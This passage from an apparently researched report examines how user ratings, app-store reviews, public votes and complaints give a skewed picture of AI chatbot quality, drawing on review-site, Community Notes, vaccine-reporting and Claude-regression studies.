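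Hall takes this as evidence that Americans don't want an AI that echoes their politics. That may be right, but people who like an answer may also be more likely to call it unslanted, which would make part of the result circular.

Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, asked 7,434 Americans whether they approved of an AI answer, and whether it was biased, was fair and included their own view. The replies were so closely correlated that they seemed to measure a single thing. A developer who adds a "biased" tick-box to the thumbs-down menu may therefore learn little more than that the user disliked the answer.

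Of the political experiments, this study also most closely resembles a thumbs-up button. Participants first gave their position on four of 20 issues, such as abortion or gun control, and then read one answer on each without knowing which model had written it. Some answers were the default responses of five leading models. Others came from GPT-5.4, which the researchers had told to argue for one side or the other, or to give each side a short paragraph.

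People on opposite sides of an issue rated the balanced answers similarly, with approval differing by less than 5% on average. Their approval of these answers was less than 10% lower than their approval of answers that took their own side. The default answers from GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama were more divisive. On average, liberals approved of them more than conservatives did, although the pattern varied by issue and some defaults leaned the other way.

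Grok, xAI's model, was the exception, with no overall liberal lean. In Hall's 2025 round it had been the most left-slanted of the major models. A company's reputation for bias can go out of date within months, though it's hard to say how much Grok itself had changed, because the two studies tested different versions and asked different questions, one about perceived slant and the other about approval.

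A gap in ratings between the parties doesn't prove that the raters are biased. If a default answer leans left, a conservative who clicks thumbs-down may be judging it accurately, and a liberal who clicks thumbs-up may have overlooked the lean. The gap is small on balanced answers, which suggests that much of the disagreement over the defaults comes from the answers themselves.

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback from real users is likely to be more partisan than these ratings. Stray and colleagues took their questions from Reddit posts, so participants were judging answers to somebody else's questions. They found that approval was lower when the question was politically charged. Partisans who use a chatbot write their own questions, and probably more charged ones, so they may see worse answers than other users. *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception*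 (2025) found that the effect of ChatGPT's accuracy labels on headline ratings depended on readers' political alignment.

### Harsh raters and careful raters

Two skeptics might both click thumbs-down in the earlier example, where the chatbot wrongly names Australia as the first country to let women vote in national elections. One does so because they know it was New Zealand, while the other knows nothing about the subject and would have clicked thumbs-down on the correct answer too. Most of the experiments above couldn't tell these two people apart, because they used advice, stories or political opinions, which have no agreed right answer.

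One study did have known right answers, though it asked a different question. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) showed 254 Czech speakers pairs of short texts and asked which text in each pair a human had written. Participants who learned after each pair whether they were right chose correctly 65% of the time, compared with 55% for the others and the 50% expected from guessing.

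The researchers expected people with a positive attitude to AI to be more accurate, but found no consistent pattern across the nine statements they used to measure attitudes. Among people who got feedback, only a preference for avoiding AI in important writing was linked to higher accuracy, while among those who got none, the only link was with the belief that AI writes grammatically. Testing nine statements in two groups would likely produce about one such result by chance, although the link with grammar was strong enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance. That belief is also closer to knowledge of AI than to enthusiasm for it.

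So neither camp had a clear advantage in recognizing AI text. But participants were mostly young and highly educated, and recognizing a machine's style is a different skill from noticing a false statement, so skeptics could still be better at finding errors. Participants who got no feedback did worst when they felt most certain, scoring below chance at the top of the confidence scale. Users who click thumbs-down also seldom find out whether they were right, so developers shouldn't assume that the angriest complaints are the most accurate.

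Researchers can tell a harsh rater from a careful one only if they already know which answers are accurate. They could take a set of correct answers and plant an error in half of them. They would measure participants' attitudes to AI some weeks earlier, so that the answers couldn't influence those attitudes. They would then compare how often enthusiasts and skeptics mark down the flawed answers and how often they mark down the sound ones.

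| Group | Flawed answers marked down | Sound answers marked down | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enthusiasts | 30% | 10% | 0.76 |
| Skeptics who are harsher | 60% | 30% | 0.78 |
| Skeptics who are more careful | 60% | 10% | 1.53 |

Both groups of skeptics catch twice as many errors as the enthusiasts. The harsher skeptics do so by marking down more answers, both sound and flawed, while the careful ones are better at telling the two apart. The last column shows *d′*, a standard measure of that ability. It equals *z*(flawed answers marked down) − *z*(sound answers marked down), where *z* converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve. Subtracting the percentages themselves would give the harsher skeptics a lead of 30 points to 20 over the enthusiasts, even though the two groups are almost equally skilled.

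To make the result easier to interpret, the researchers could randomly label each answer as written by an AI or a person. Skeptics are prejudiced against AI if they mark down sound answers more often than enthusiasts do only under the AI label, and just strict if they do so under both labels. Participants could also highlight whatever they think is wrong, which would show whether those who mark down a flawed answer have found the error.

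Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ordinary use can't replace this experiment, because a developer usually doesn't know which of the rated answers were correct and shouldn't plant errors in answers that people may rely on. The developer could instead recruit a panel of enthusiasts and skeptics and show them old answers that experts have since checked.

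## What do review sites, app stores and public voting show about committed raters?

Most people who could rate something online don't, and those who do tend to have strong opinions. On shopping sites, this makes ratings cluster at one star and five stars. On X, the busiest volunteer fact-checkers appear to be the most partisan. In early 2026, a protest against OpenAI multiplied ChatGPT's one-star reviews about a hundredfold in three days. Unlike the participants in the rating experiments, these people decided for themselves whether to respond and what to rate. Most of the evidence comes from shopping and social media, and the main exceptions are ChatGPT's app-store reviews and the votes on Arena, a website where the public compares AI models.

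### Why ratings cluster at the extremes

For *Why do Online Product Reviews have a J-shaped Distribution?*, Hu, Pavlou and Zhang (2007) collected about 4.25 million Amazon reviews of some 80,000 books, DVDs and videos. In each category, 72% to 78% of the reviews gave four or five stars. A smaller cluster gave one star, so a chart of the ratings looks like a lopsided J.

Hu and colleagues tested whether each product's ratings had a single peak, as people's heights do. Among products with at least 20 reviews, 90% failed the test. That figure is probably too high, because the test is meant for measurements that can take any value, and whole-star ratings can fail it without having two real peaks. More than half of the products that averaged around five stars also failed, though they can't have had many unhappy reviewers. More convincingly, the charts show that even products averaging about three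 stars had clusters of ratings at both ends, so a middling average usually meant that reviewers disagreed.

The researchers proposed two causes. First, people mostly buy what they expect to like, so many of a product's likely critics never own it. Second, buyers with mild opinions seldom bother to write a review.

To check this, they gave a randomly chosen music CD to 66 students and asked all of them to review it, and 60 did. Fewer than 10% of the students gave it one star or five, compared with more than 60% of the CD's reviewers on Amazon. The students' average was 3.12 stars and Amazon's was 3.54. Students who felt more strongly about the CD also said they would be more willing to post a review.

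The experiment used only one CD and changed two things at once, because the students hadn't chosen the CD and the researchers asked all of them to review it. A later study by Verena Schoenmueller, Oded Netzer and Florian Stahl (2020) separated the two by asking about 300 students to review a restaurant they had visited or a book they had read, so all of them had chosen the product. Half reviewed the most recent one, and half reviewed one they had reviewed before or would be most likely to review. Ratings in the first group peaked at four stars, while ratings in the second clustered at the extremes. The pattern can therefore arise just because people with mild opinions don't post reviews, even when everyone chose the product.

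Hu and colleagues also worked out mathematically how the two causes combine. In their model, a person's satisfaction is the product's true quality plus a personal element that follows a bell curve. People buy only if their satisfaction would exceed the price, and they write a review only if it falls below a lower cutoff or above an upper one. The average review matches the true quality only if

φ(*l*) = φ(*p*) + φ(*h*)

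where *l*, *h* and *p* are the lower cutoff, the upper cutoff and the price, each measured in standard deviations from the true quality, and φ is the height of the bell curve at that point.

For example, suppose the 7% of people who would like a product least never buy it, and only people more than one standard deviation from the average write reviews. The model then gives these errors:

| Who buys | Who writes reviews | Error in the average rating |
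|---|---|---|
| Everyone | All buyers | None |
| Everyone | Only buyers with strong opinions | None |
| All but the 7% who would like it least | All buyers | 0.14 standard deviations too high |
| All but the 7% who would like it least | Only buyers with strong opinions | 0.54 standard deviations too high |

In this example, silence from moderate buyers doesn't skew the ratings by itself, because the strong opinions on either side balance out. But it makes the absence of the harshest critics skew them almost four times as much, since there are fewer other reviews to dilute it. Something similar could happen with a chatbot if its harshest critics don't use it and most of its users never click a rating button.

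Another problem with thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings is that they have no middle option. Suppose 100 users love a chatbot, 100 hate it and 800 think it's fine. If asked, those 800 would click thumbs-up, so the true approval rate is 90%. But if 10% of the users with strong feelings respond and only 1% of the others do, the developer receives 18 thumbs-up and 10 thumbs-down, an approval rate of 64%. Silence from moderate users can therefore make a chatbot look worse than it is. The absence of its critics has the opposite effect, and a developer who knows only the thumbs totals can't tell which effect is larger.

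### Occasional and frequent reviewers

People who review often write less extreme reviews, at least for restaurants. Besides their experiment, Schoenmueller, Netzer and Stahl analyzed more than 280 million reviews from 25 websites. Columbia Business School, where Netzer teaches, says many of the reviews were extreme and most of those were positive. One-star and five-star ratings dominated on Amazon, but fewer than 30% of ratings were at the extremes on MovieLens, RateBeer and Netflix. The number of reviews per person accounted for 39% of the variation between sites.

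Sites differ in many ways, so the researchers also compared frequent and infrequent reviewers of the same restaurants on Yelp. Infrequent reviewers gave one or five stars in 57% of their reviews, compared with 36% for frequent reviewers. A survey of 95 Yelp reviewers suggested that this was because frequent reviewers rated a larger share of the restaurants they visited, including the ordinary ones, and weren't simply eating out more.

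Ratings from less selective people also seem to contain more information. For the 150 films in one of the study's samples, average ratings on the film site IMDb correlated with critics' scores at 0.79, compared with 0.37 for Amazon's. The sampled IMDb reviewers had written an average of 367 reviews each, and Amazon's an average of four. IMDb probably attracts people who care more about film, which may explain part of the difference.

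In another test, the researchers paid 146 people to rate songs from a list. These raters' average ratings explained 17% of the variation in how well 39 songs sold on Amazon, whereas Amazon's own average ratings explained less than 1%, even though buyers could see them. The paid raters weren't a representative sample of music buyers either, but they didn't choose which songs to rate. A developer may learn more from a few hundred ratings of randomly chosen answers than from a much larger number of volunteered ratings.

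### How one early vote changes later ones

People's ratings also depend on the ratings they can already see. *Social Influence Bias* (Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, 2013) reports a five-month experiment on a news site where users voted on one another's comments. The researchers randomly gave some new comments an artificial up-vote, others a down-vote, and left the rest alone. Because the assignment was random, any later difference in scores had to come from the vote rather than the comments' quality.

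An early up-vote made the next viewer 32% more likely to vote the comment up, and raised its final score by 25% on average. Down-votes attracted some further down-votes, but other users cancelled them out, so they had no lasting effect on the score. According to MIT News, the experiment covered 101,281 comments, and up-votes led to more up-votes in discussions of politics, business, and culture and society, but not in those about economics or IT. The effect also depended on whether people were looking at comments by friends or enemies.

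The early vote might have changed people's opinions or attracted a different sort of voter. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, writes that the team found little evidence for the second explanation. The artificial votes led more people to vote without attracting any particular type of person, and they changed how often the same groups voted up.

A thumbs-up on a chatbot's answer is normally private, so it can't sway the next user in this way, but app-store reviews and Reddit posts are public. Many of the first people to try a new model are likely to be enthusiasts, and their praise, if visible, could lead later users who would otherwise have been lukewarm to give higher ratings. On Amazon and Yelp, however, the share of five-star ratings falls as reviews accumulate, so early praise evidently doesn't always keep later ratings high.

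### ChatGPT's one-star reviews

In late February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for "all lawful purposes", which could have included surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply-chain risk. Hours later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had reached its own agreement with the Pentagon.

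*Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes how users spread the message "Cancel ChatGPT" on Reddit and X and posted guides to deleting accounts and moving to Claude. Some accused Altman of opportunism because he had earlier supported Anthropic's position. Altman replied that the agreement contained the same core safeguards Anthropic had asked for, including a ban on domestic mass surveillance.

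The protest soon reached the app stores. In *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, Lee (2026) cites data from the app-data company Sensor Tower showing that one-star reviews of ChatGPT in Apple's App Store rose 775% on Saturday, February 28. Lee gives a count only for the following Monday, but we can work backwards from it using the percentages.

| Date | Change from the day before | Approximate number of one-star reviews |
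|---|---|---|
| Friday, February 27 | Not given | 50 |
| Saturday, February 28 | Up 775% | 430 |
| Sunday, March 1 | Up 100% | 860 |
| Monday, March 2 | Up 480% | More than 5,000 |

The 775% rise amounted to fewer than 400 extra reviews, while Monday's smaller percentage rise added more than 4,000. Five-star reviews fell by half over the weekend and by another 42% on Monday, so there was no sign of fans offsetting the protest the way users of the news site had offset unfair down-votes.

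Some users also uninstalled ChatGPT. US uninstalls rose 295% on the Saturday, compared with an average daily rise of 9% over the previous month. But the number of daily US users was only about 2% lower than a week earlier. Anyone judging by the one-star reviews would have greatly overestimated how many users were leaving.

Neither Lee nor Quiroz-Gutierrez reports any change in ChatGPT's answers that weekend. The new ratings mostly measured how many people objected to the agreement strongly enough to say so in public. Many of these ratings were probably sincere, since someone who thinks an app's maker has done something wrong isn't lying when they give the app one star. The same people may also have hoped to hurt the company, which would make their ratings strategic reporting as well.

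A one-star review of this kind is not evidence about whether ChatGPT gives correct medical advice or writes working code, since the same person might have had a helpful conversation with it an hour earlier. However, the agreement could make the product worse for users who worry that the government could read their conversations, even if every answer stays the same. A developer could count the reviews that mention privacy, and test answer quality separately by running the same questions before and after the surge.

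Early ratings from Claude's new users need the same caution, because they could overstate the model's quality. The app rose to first place in Apple's US App Store that weekend, but the people who downloaded it were often rewarding Anthropic's decision and may have had more goodwill than ordinary new users. The movement against OpenAI also outlasted the first surge of reviews. In June, Caswell (2026), in *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT*, reported that a youth-led group called QuitGPT was still urging people to leave.

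### How Steam handled a review bomb

*Review bombing* is a sudden wave of hostile reviews over something other than the product's quality. A well-documented case happened in September 2017 on Steam, Valve's online shop for computer games. The YouTuber PewDiePie used a racist slur during a livestream, and Campo Santo, the small studio behind the game *Firewatch*, responded by filing a copyright claim against one of his videos of the game. His fans then posted many negative reviews of *Firewatch*, although the game hadn't changed.

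Valve left the reviews up and added a chart to each game's page showing positive and negative reviews over time, so that shoppers could spot a sudden surge and read what had caused it. Shoppers had to do this work themselves, and the hostile reviews still counted toward a game's overall score. In 2019, Valve began using software to flag unusual bursts of reviews, and its staff check whether the complaints are about the game. If they decide the burst is off-topic, the score leaves out every review from that period. The reviews stay visible, and users can choose to see a score that includes them.

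This method also discards honest reviews from people who happened to post during the surge, and it requires Valve's staff to decide what counts as off-topic. They debated complaints about copy-protection software, which some players care about a great deal and others never notice, and classed them as off-topic. An AI developer would face a similar choice over users who object to a military contract because they fear for their privacy.

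For AI oversight, it seems better to keep protest reviews but leave them out of the quality score than to delete them. A surge of protest reviews might hide reports of a real fault, especially if a company changes its model in the same week it angers its users. *Firewatch* was a simpler case because players could see that the game hadn't changed, while a chatbot's users often can't tell whether the model has.

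### Party loyalty on Birdwatch

In 2021, Twitter (now X) launched Birdwatch, a crowd fact-checking scheme in which volunteers could flag a tweet as misleading, write a note explaining why, and rate one another's notes. Jennifer Allen, Cameron Martel and David Rand studied the pilot, and MIT Sloan's *New research highlights how Twitter is working to reduce spread of misinformation* (2022) summarizes their results. Volunteers were more likely to fact-check tweets by members of the other party than by members of their own, Democrats by a factor of three and Republicans by a factor of 1.5.

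These two figures could arise even if Democrats and Republicans were equally partisan. They would fit a partisan preference of about 2.1 on each side if Republicans' tweets also drew about 1.4 times as many fact-checks overall, whether because Republicans posted more or because more of their tweets were misleading. The study can't confirm this split, but some partisan preference must exist, because each side mainly checked the other.

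Party had a large effect on how the volunteers rated notes, too.

| Who wrote the note | Democrats who rated it helpful | Republicans who rated it helpful |
|---|---|---|
| A Democrat | 83.1% | 25.9% |
| A Republican | 43.3% | 87.1% |

These gaps of 44 and 57 points are far wider than the gap of less than 5% that Stray and colleagues found for balanced AI answers. The notes may have been less balanced than those answers. The volunteers had also chosen to join a fact-checking scheme, picked the notes they rated, and knew their ratings could affect what others saw. Any of these differences could make ratings more partisan, and all are more typical of public voting than of a survey.

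Reports made from partisan motives can still be accurate. Rand pointed out that the scheme could work well if each party mostly flags the other's false tweets. Professional fact-checkers examined 57 of the tweets that volunteers had flagged as misleading, and at least one professional agreed in 86% of cases. This was a fairly lenient test, because a tweet counted as misleading even if the other professionals disagreed. The check also covered only flagged tweets, so it couldn't measure how many false tweets people had left unflagged because they came from their own side.

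The same applies to complaints about AI. Skeptics who search for embarrassing mistakes may find real ones, but the number of complaints about a subject would partly depend on which subjects they chose to search.

*From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025), a review of the scheme's first four years, reports that partisanship often predicted people's judgements better than the content did, but that ratings of non-political posts were substantially less biased. Most requests to a chatbot are presumably about non-political subjects such as code, homework and recipes, so the Birdwatch figures are a better guide to ratings of political answers than to thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in general.

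### The busiest raters on Community Notes

Community Notes, called Birdwatch until 2022, shows a note publicly only if people who have usually disagreed in the past agree that it is helpful. In *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes*, Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026) studied all 184 million ratings that about 1.3 million people submitted up to December 2025. The most active 20% of raters supplied about 80% of the ratings.

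The researchers estimated each rater's politics from their ratings of notes on posts by known Democrats and Republicans. Approving a note that called a Republican's post misleading counted as a point against Republicans, and rejecting it counted as a point for them. Among people with at least 30 such ratings, even the least active tenth fell into two political camps, but the gap between the camps was much wider in the busiest tenth. The busiest raters also leaned Republican, although raters as a whole leaned slightly Democratic.

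This is the opposite of the pattern on Yelp, where frequent reviewers were the moderate ones. The two groups probably differ because they choose what to rate in different ways. Frequent Yelp reviewers cover most of the restaurants they visit, while busy raters on Community Notes keep returning to notes about the same people. Nudo and colleagues estimated that a very active rater would eventually cover about 430 different authors, compared with 970 if they had picked posts at random. A developer therefore can't assume that users who rate a lot are either more reliable or more biased. It would help to check whether they rate nearly every answer they receive or only answers on a favourite subject.

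The measure of politics is flawed and probably exaggerates the division. Someone who rated only accurate notes about false posts by Republicans, and correctly found them all helpful, would get the most extreme anti-Republican score possible. Part of the apparent bias therefore comes from which notes people choose to rate, not from unfair judgement.

The researchers then reran X's published code without the busiest raters. Removing ten people made about 3% of publicly visible notes disappear (4,587 of 152,565) and changed the status of 7,768 notes that the system had judged unhelpful. Removing 10,000 people, about 0.8% of all raters, had a much larger effect, leaving only a 69% overlap between the original and new sets of unhelpful notes.

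Nudo and colleagues call the system "structurally unstable", which seems too strong for the first result, since 97% of visible notes survived. They also don't report a comparison in which they removed the same number of ratings at random, so it's hard to know how much of the change came from the busiest raters' politics and how much from having less data. Still, ten volunteers out of more than a million shouldn't be able to decide whether thousands of notes appear.

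Raters can also change the outcome after a note goes public. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) finds that once a note is on display, raters with dissimilar views tend to judge it more negatively than others do. Leaving out those later ratings raised estimated helpfulness most for notes that had since disappeared. Wider exposure therefore changes who rates a note, and a newly launched model might similarly attract critics who had ignored the test version.

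Partisan raters can still agree about quality. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) compares notes written by language models and by people. Raters on the left, in the centre and on the right all found the AI-written notes helpful more often. Among centrists, the AI notes scored about 10 points higher on a scale where people's notes averaged around 78.5. "Helpful" doesn't necessarily mean accurate, and a fluent style may account for some of the difference. Still, the agreement across the three groups gives developers some reason to trust a comparison between two models when opposing camps prefer the same one.

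### Who votes on Arena?

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, is the best-known public ranking of AI models. Visitors choose between answers from two unnamed models, as on the French government's compar:IA. Arena combines the votes into a ranking, just as chess ratings combine the results of many games.

Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), who built the site, reported in *Chatbot Arena* that about 90,000 people had cast some 240,000 votes by January 2024. They expected most voters to be hobbyists and researchers keen to try the latest models, many of whom would count as enthusiasts under this report's definitions. Experts who judged a sample of the same answers agreed with the public's votes 72% to 83% of the time, only slightly less often than they agreed with one another.

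Choosing between two answers removes one bias that affects star ratings, because someone who loves AI in general can't give both answers a higher score. Hiding the models' names also limits brand loyalty, but a devoted user might still recognize a favourite by its habits, such as frequent headings or a chatty tone. Arena discards votes when a model reveals its identity during the conversation and looks for suspicious voting patterns, but it can't directly observe why people vote as they do.

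Hiding the models' names also does not change who votes. If hobbyists ask harder programming questions than most people do, or prefer longer answers, the ranking will reflect that even when every vote is honest.

The companies being ranked can introduce a different kind of selection. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Arena had let a few large developers test many private versions of a model and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. Even if 27 versions were equally good, the highest-scoring one would on average score about two standard errors above its true level. The researchers also estimated that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of all Arena's data, while 83 open-weight models had together received about 30%. Developers could use this data to train models to suit Arena's voters. Arena's operators disputed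 parts of this account and said that any developer could submit more models.

In April 2025, Meta submitted an experimental version of Llama 4 tuned for conversation, which reached second place. The version Meta had released to the public later came 32nd. The earlier ranking would have misled people about the model they could use even if every voter had been impartial and honest.

Arena has since become a business that sells evaluations to AI developers, including some whose models it ranks. In January 2026 it raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.7 billion and took its present name. It has many more voters than the early site had, which makes its scores more precise. But if the new voters have much the same tastes as the old ones, the ranking will be no more representative of people who never visit the site.

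## How well do complaints and bug reports reveal real faults?

Complaints have led AI developers to real faults that their own tests missed, but the number of complaints is a poor guide to how common or serious a fault is. Bug reports and thumbs-down clicks form a *passive reporting system*, which records only the problems people choose to report. Regulators monitor the side effects of drugs and vaccines in much the same way, and medical researchers have measured how politics and publicity affect those reports. For AI, the best evidence is developers' accounts of what they found after users complained that a model had got worse.

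### Politics and vaccine side effects

Since 1990, the US government has run the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System, where patients, clinicians and manufacturers can report any symptom that might result from a vaccine. *Reports of COVID-19 Vaccine Adverse Events in Predominantly Republican vs Democratic States* (Asch, Luo and Chen, 2024) analyzed 620,456 reports about COVID-19 vaccines in adults and compared each state's reporting rate with its Republican vote share in the 2020 presidential election.

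For every 10-point increase in a state's Republican vote share, the odds of a report per vaccinated person rose by 5%. The odds of a severe report, one involving death, a threat to life, an emergency visit, a hospital stay or disability, rose by 25%. At those rates, the odds in a state that voted 60% Republican would be 10% higher for any report and 56% higher for a severe one than in a state that voted 40% Republican.

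Asch and colleagues used flu vaccines as a check. If clinicians in Republican states were more diligent about paperwork, or their patients were frailer, those states should also have had more flu vaccine reports. The researchers found no such link, which suggests that the cause was related to COVID vaccines in particular.

The comparison with flu vaccines is more convincing for severe reports than for reports in general. Each extra point of Republican vote share went with 6.5 more COVID vaccine reports per million people vaccinated, and 0.1 more flu vaccine reports. But COVID vaccines drew 49 times as many reports overall, so the two increases may be proportionally similar. Severe reports rose with Republican vote share for COVID vaccines but not for flu vaccines.

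The data are by state, so they can't show who filed the extra reports. Democrats in Republican states could have filed them, though Asch and colleagues reasonably consider this unlikely. A bigger worry is that states differ in ways that affect reports about COVID vaccines but not flu vaccines. COVID killed more people in conservative areas, and some patients who caught the virus soon after vaccination may have blamed the vaccine for their hospital stay. Vote share also explained only about a tenth of the variation between states.

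Even if politics does explain the link, Republicans may have reported too much or Democrats too little. The study fits either explanation.

Farabee and Hawken (2023), in *Perceptions of COVID-19 vaccine side effects by political affiliation*, surveyed 1,259 Republicans and Democrats. Among those who had been vaccinated, 21% of Republicans and 25% of Democrats had noticed significant side effects, a difference that could be due to chance. But the odds that Republicans would recommend the vaccine based on their experience were 60% lower. So people who had similar experiences drew different conclusions. The comparison leaves out the vaccine's strongest opponents, though, because it covers only people who had received a dose, which 59% of the Republicans and 84% of the Democrats had done.

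Hostility to one product might also increase complaints about another. *Is partisan conflict over COVID-19 vaccination eroding support for childhood vaccine mandates?* (Motta, 2023) compared reports about childhood measles vaccines in the eight most Republican and eight most Democratic states. The gap between the two groups widened after COVID vaccines became widely available, but only one of four tests met the usual standard for statistical significance, so the evidence is weak.

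### How publicity increases reports

In 2017, New Zealand moved 45,000 patients to a new generic version of the antidepressant venlafaxine. The country's drug-safety center at first received about six reports of side effects a month. MacKrill, Gamble and Petrie (2020), in *The Effect of Television and Print News Stories on the Nocebo Responding*, found that reports rose to about 26 a month when newspapers covered patients' complaints, and to 79 a month while the main television news ran four items on the subject. The center received only 24 reports in total in the month before the television coverage and the three months after it.

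Patients also reported what they had heard about. Reports of suicidal thoughts, which the bulletins mentioned, rose from fewer than one a month to 24, while reports of dizziness, which the bulletins didn't mention, rose only to seven. One bulletin announced that more than 200 people had reported reactions to the drug, so earlier reports had become part of the publicity.

MacKrill and colleagues attribute the surge to the *nocebo effect*, in which people who expect a treatment to harm them develop symptoms or blame it for ones they already had. The reports alone can't prove this. The researchers cite estimates that fewer than 10% of drug reactions reach a national database. If patients had previously reported fewer than one reaction in 13, publicity could have produced the whole increase just by persuading more of them to report.

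*Comprehensive Analysis of Gastrointestinal Injury Induced by Nonsteroidal Anti-Inflammatory Drugs* lists drug-safety analysts' names for several of these patterns. The *notoriety effect* is an increase in reports of a side effect after publicity about it, and the *spillover effect* is an accompanying increase in reports for similar drugs. The *Weber effect* is a surge of reports just after a drug goes on sale, followed by a decline. A newly launched AI model could attract a similar surge even if it were better than the old one.

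To allow for publicity, analysts compare products. They often use the *reporting odds ratio*:

ROR = (*a*/*b*) / (*c*/*d*)

Here *a* is the number of reports that link the drug to a particular side effect, and *b* is the number of other reports about that drug. The corresponding counts for other drugs are *c* and *d*. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 reports about other drugs mention hair loss.

| Situation | Hair-loss reports for the drug | Other reports for the drug | ROR |
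|---|---|---|---|
| Before publicity | 40 | 960 | 4.1 |
| Publicity doubles every kind of report | 80 | 1,920 | 4.1 |
| Publicity triples hair-loss reports only | 120 | 960 | 12.4 |

The ratio therefore corrects for general publicity about a drug, but not for publicity about a specific side effect. Analysts faced this problem with semaglutide and tirzepatide, two widely publicized drugs for diabetes and weight loss. *Alopecia Risk With GLP‐1 Receptor Agonists* describes a jump in reports of hair loss around the time US regulators flagged it in 2023, and could not rule out media attention as the cause.

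Analysts can also look at individual patients. If hair loss stops when someone gives up the drug and returns when they restart it, publicity is a less likely explanation. AI developers can run this test much more easily by switching a suspect change off and on and asking the model the same questions. They also know how many requests each model has handled. Drug regulators often don't know how many people have taken a drug, so, as *Real-world pharmacovigilance analysis of adverse events* points out, they can't calculate how often a side effect really occurs.

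Despite these problems, voluntary reports have revealed important dangers from medicines, as *COVID‐19 in pregnancy* notes.

### Complaints that Claude had got worse

Anthropic has twice traced complaints about Claude's quality to faults it had caused. In early August 2025, some users began to say that Claude's answers had got worse. According to Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), a bug introduced on August 5 was sending about 0.8% of requests for one model, Sonnet 4, to the wrong servers. Two more bugs followed on August 25 and 26. On August 29, a routine change to how Anthropic spread work across its servers made the first bug affect many more requests, reaching 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour on August 31.

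At first, staff found the complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. A made-up example shows why. Suppose a model fails on 10% of requests, and a million people make 20 requests each in a week. By chance, about 11,000 of them will see six or more failures, at least three times the average. If 0.8% of requests now go to the wrong server and fail twice as often, the overall failure rate rises only from 10% to 10.08%, and even if 16% of requests go there, it rises only to 11.6%.

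Individual users could have a much worse experience than these averages suggest. Once a request went to the wrong server, follow-up messages usually went there too, so some people got a run of bad answers while others got none. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had at least one message misrouted.

Anthropic's tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't submitted as feedback, so complaints that included the conversation gave them evidence they couldn't easily get otherwise. But the complaints seemed to contradict one another because the three bugs caused different symptoms on different hardware.

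Anthropic began investigating in late August, when complaints had become more frequent and persistent. In its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), the company thanked users for detailed reports that helped it isolate the bugs. Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of an English answer were easier to recognize as a fault than an answer that seemed a bit less clever, since that judgment might be a matter of taste. Engineers never reproduced one suspected fault in Sonnet 4, so they took the precaution of reversing the change that might have caused it.

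A second wave of complaints began in early March 2026, mostly about Claude Code. The Axios article *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) describes users sharing anecdotes, test results and prompts online to work out what had changed. In April, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three separate changes.

| Dates | Cause | What users noticed |
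|---|---|---|
| August 5 – September 4, 2025 | Requests sent to the wrong servers | Worse answers, often several in a row |
| August 25 – September 2, 2025 | Server settings that corrupted output | Foreign characters and errors in code |
| From August 25–26, 2025 | Compiler bug that dropped likely words | The same prompt worked once and then failed |
| March 4 – April 7, 2026 | Less reasoning by default | Claude seemed less intelligent |
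| March 26 – April 10, 2026 | Bug that kept deleting earlier reasoning | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools |
| April 16–20, 2026 | Instruction to write shorter answers | Worse code |

Internal use and testing again didn't reproduce the problem at first. Two unrelated experiments made the deletion bug harder for staff to see, and they took more than a week to confirm the cause. Weeks of testing had also found nothing wrong with the instruction about shorter answers. Engineers then did something close to the drug-safety test. They removed lines from Claude's instructions and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop in performance.

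Users had been right that something had changed, but were less reliable about the reason. The Decoder reported that, in 2025, some suspected Anthropic of deliberately limiting Claude. Similar rumors spread in 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, found that competitors were among those claiming Anthropic was cutting quality because it lacked computing power. Anthropic denied deliberately reducing quality both times. Outsiders have to take the company's word for this, although it has an obvious interest in the answer.

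The most detailed public complaint in 2026 was partly right. Nolan describes an analysis, apparently by Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, which found that between late February and early March Claude Code had begun to read less of the existing code before editing it and to make more mistakes. The analysis linked these changes to shallower reasoning. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied that at least some of the data had probably been misread, because Anthropic had hidden part of the reasoning from view without reducing it.

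Anthropic's later account confirmed that two of the three changes affected reasoning. But the first was made on March 4, so neither can explain a decline that started in late February. In early February, Anthropic had also begun letting the model decide how much to reason about each task. That might explain the earlier part of the decline, but the company didn't list it as a fault.

The March 4 change also shows how complaints from one group can lead to a decision another group dislikes. Anthropic reduced the default amount of reasoning because some users had complained that Claude thought for too long and seemed to freeze. In its tests, the new setting made Claude slightly less capable but much faster on most tasks. Other users then complained that Claude was less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the change. Most users had kept the new default even after the company made the setting easier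 to find. Some may have preferred it and others may not have noticed it, and neither group had much reason to write in.

### Complaints without a large fault behind them

OpenAI investigated similar complaints about its coding tool, Codex, in October 2025, but *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that engineers found no single large problem that would explain a steady decline. They had moved all staff onto the version customers used, tested different hardware, and reviewed more than 100 code changes to one part of the system.

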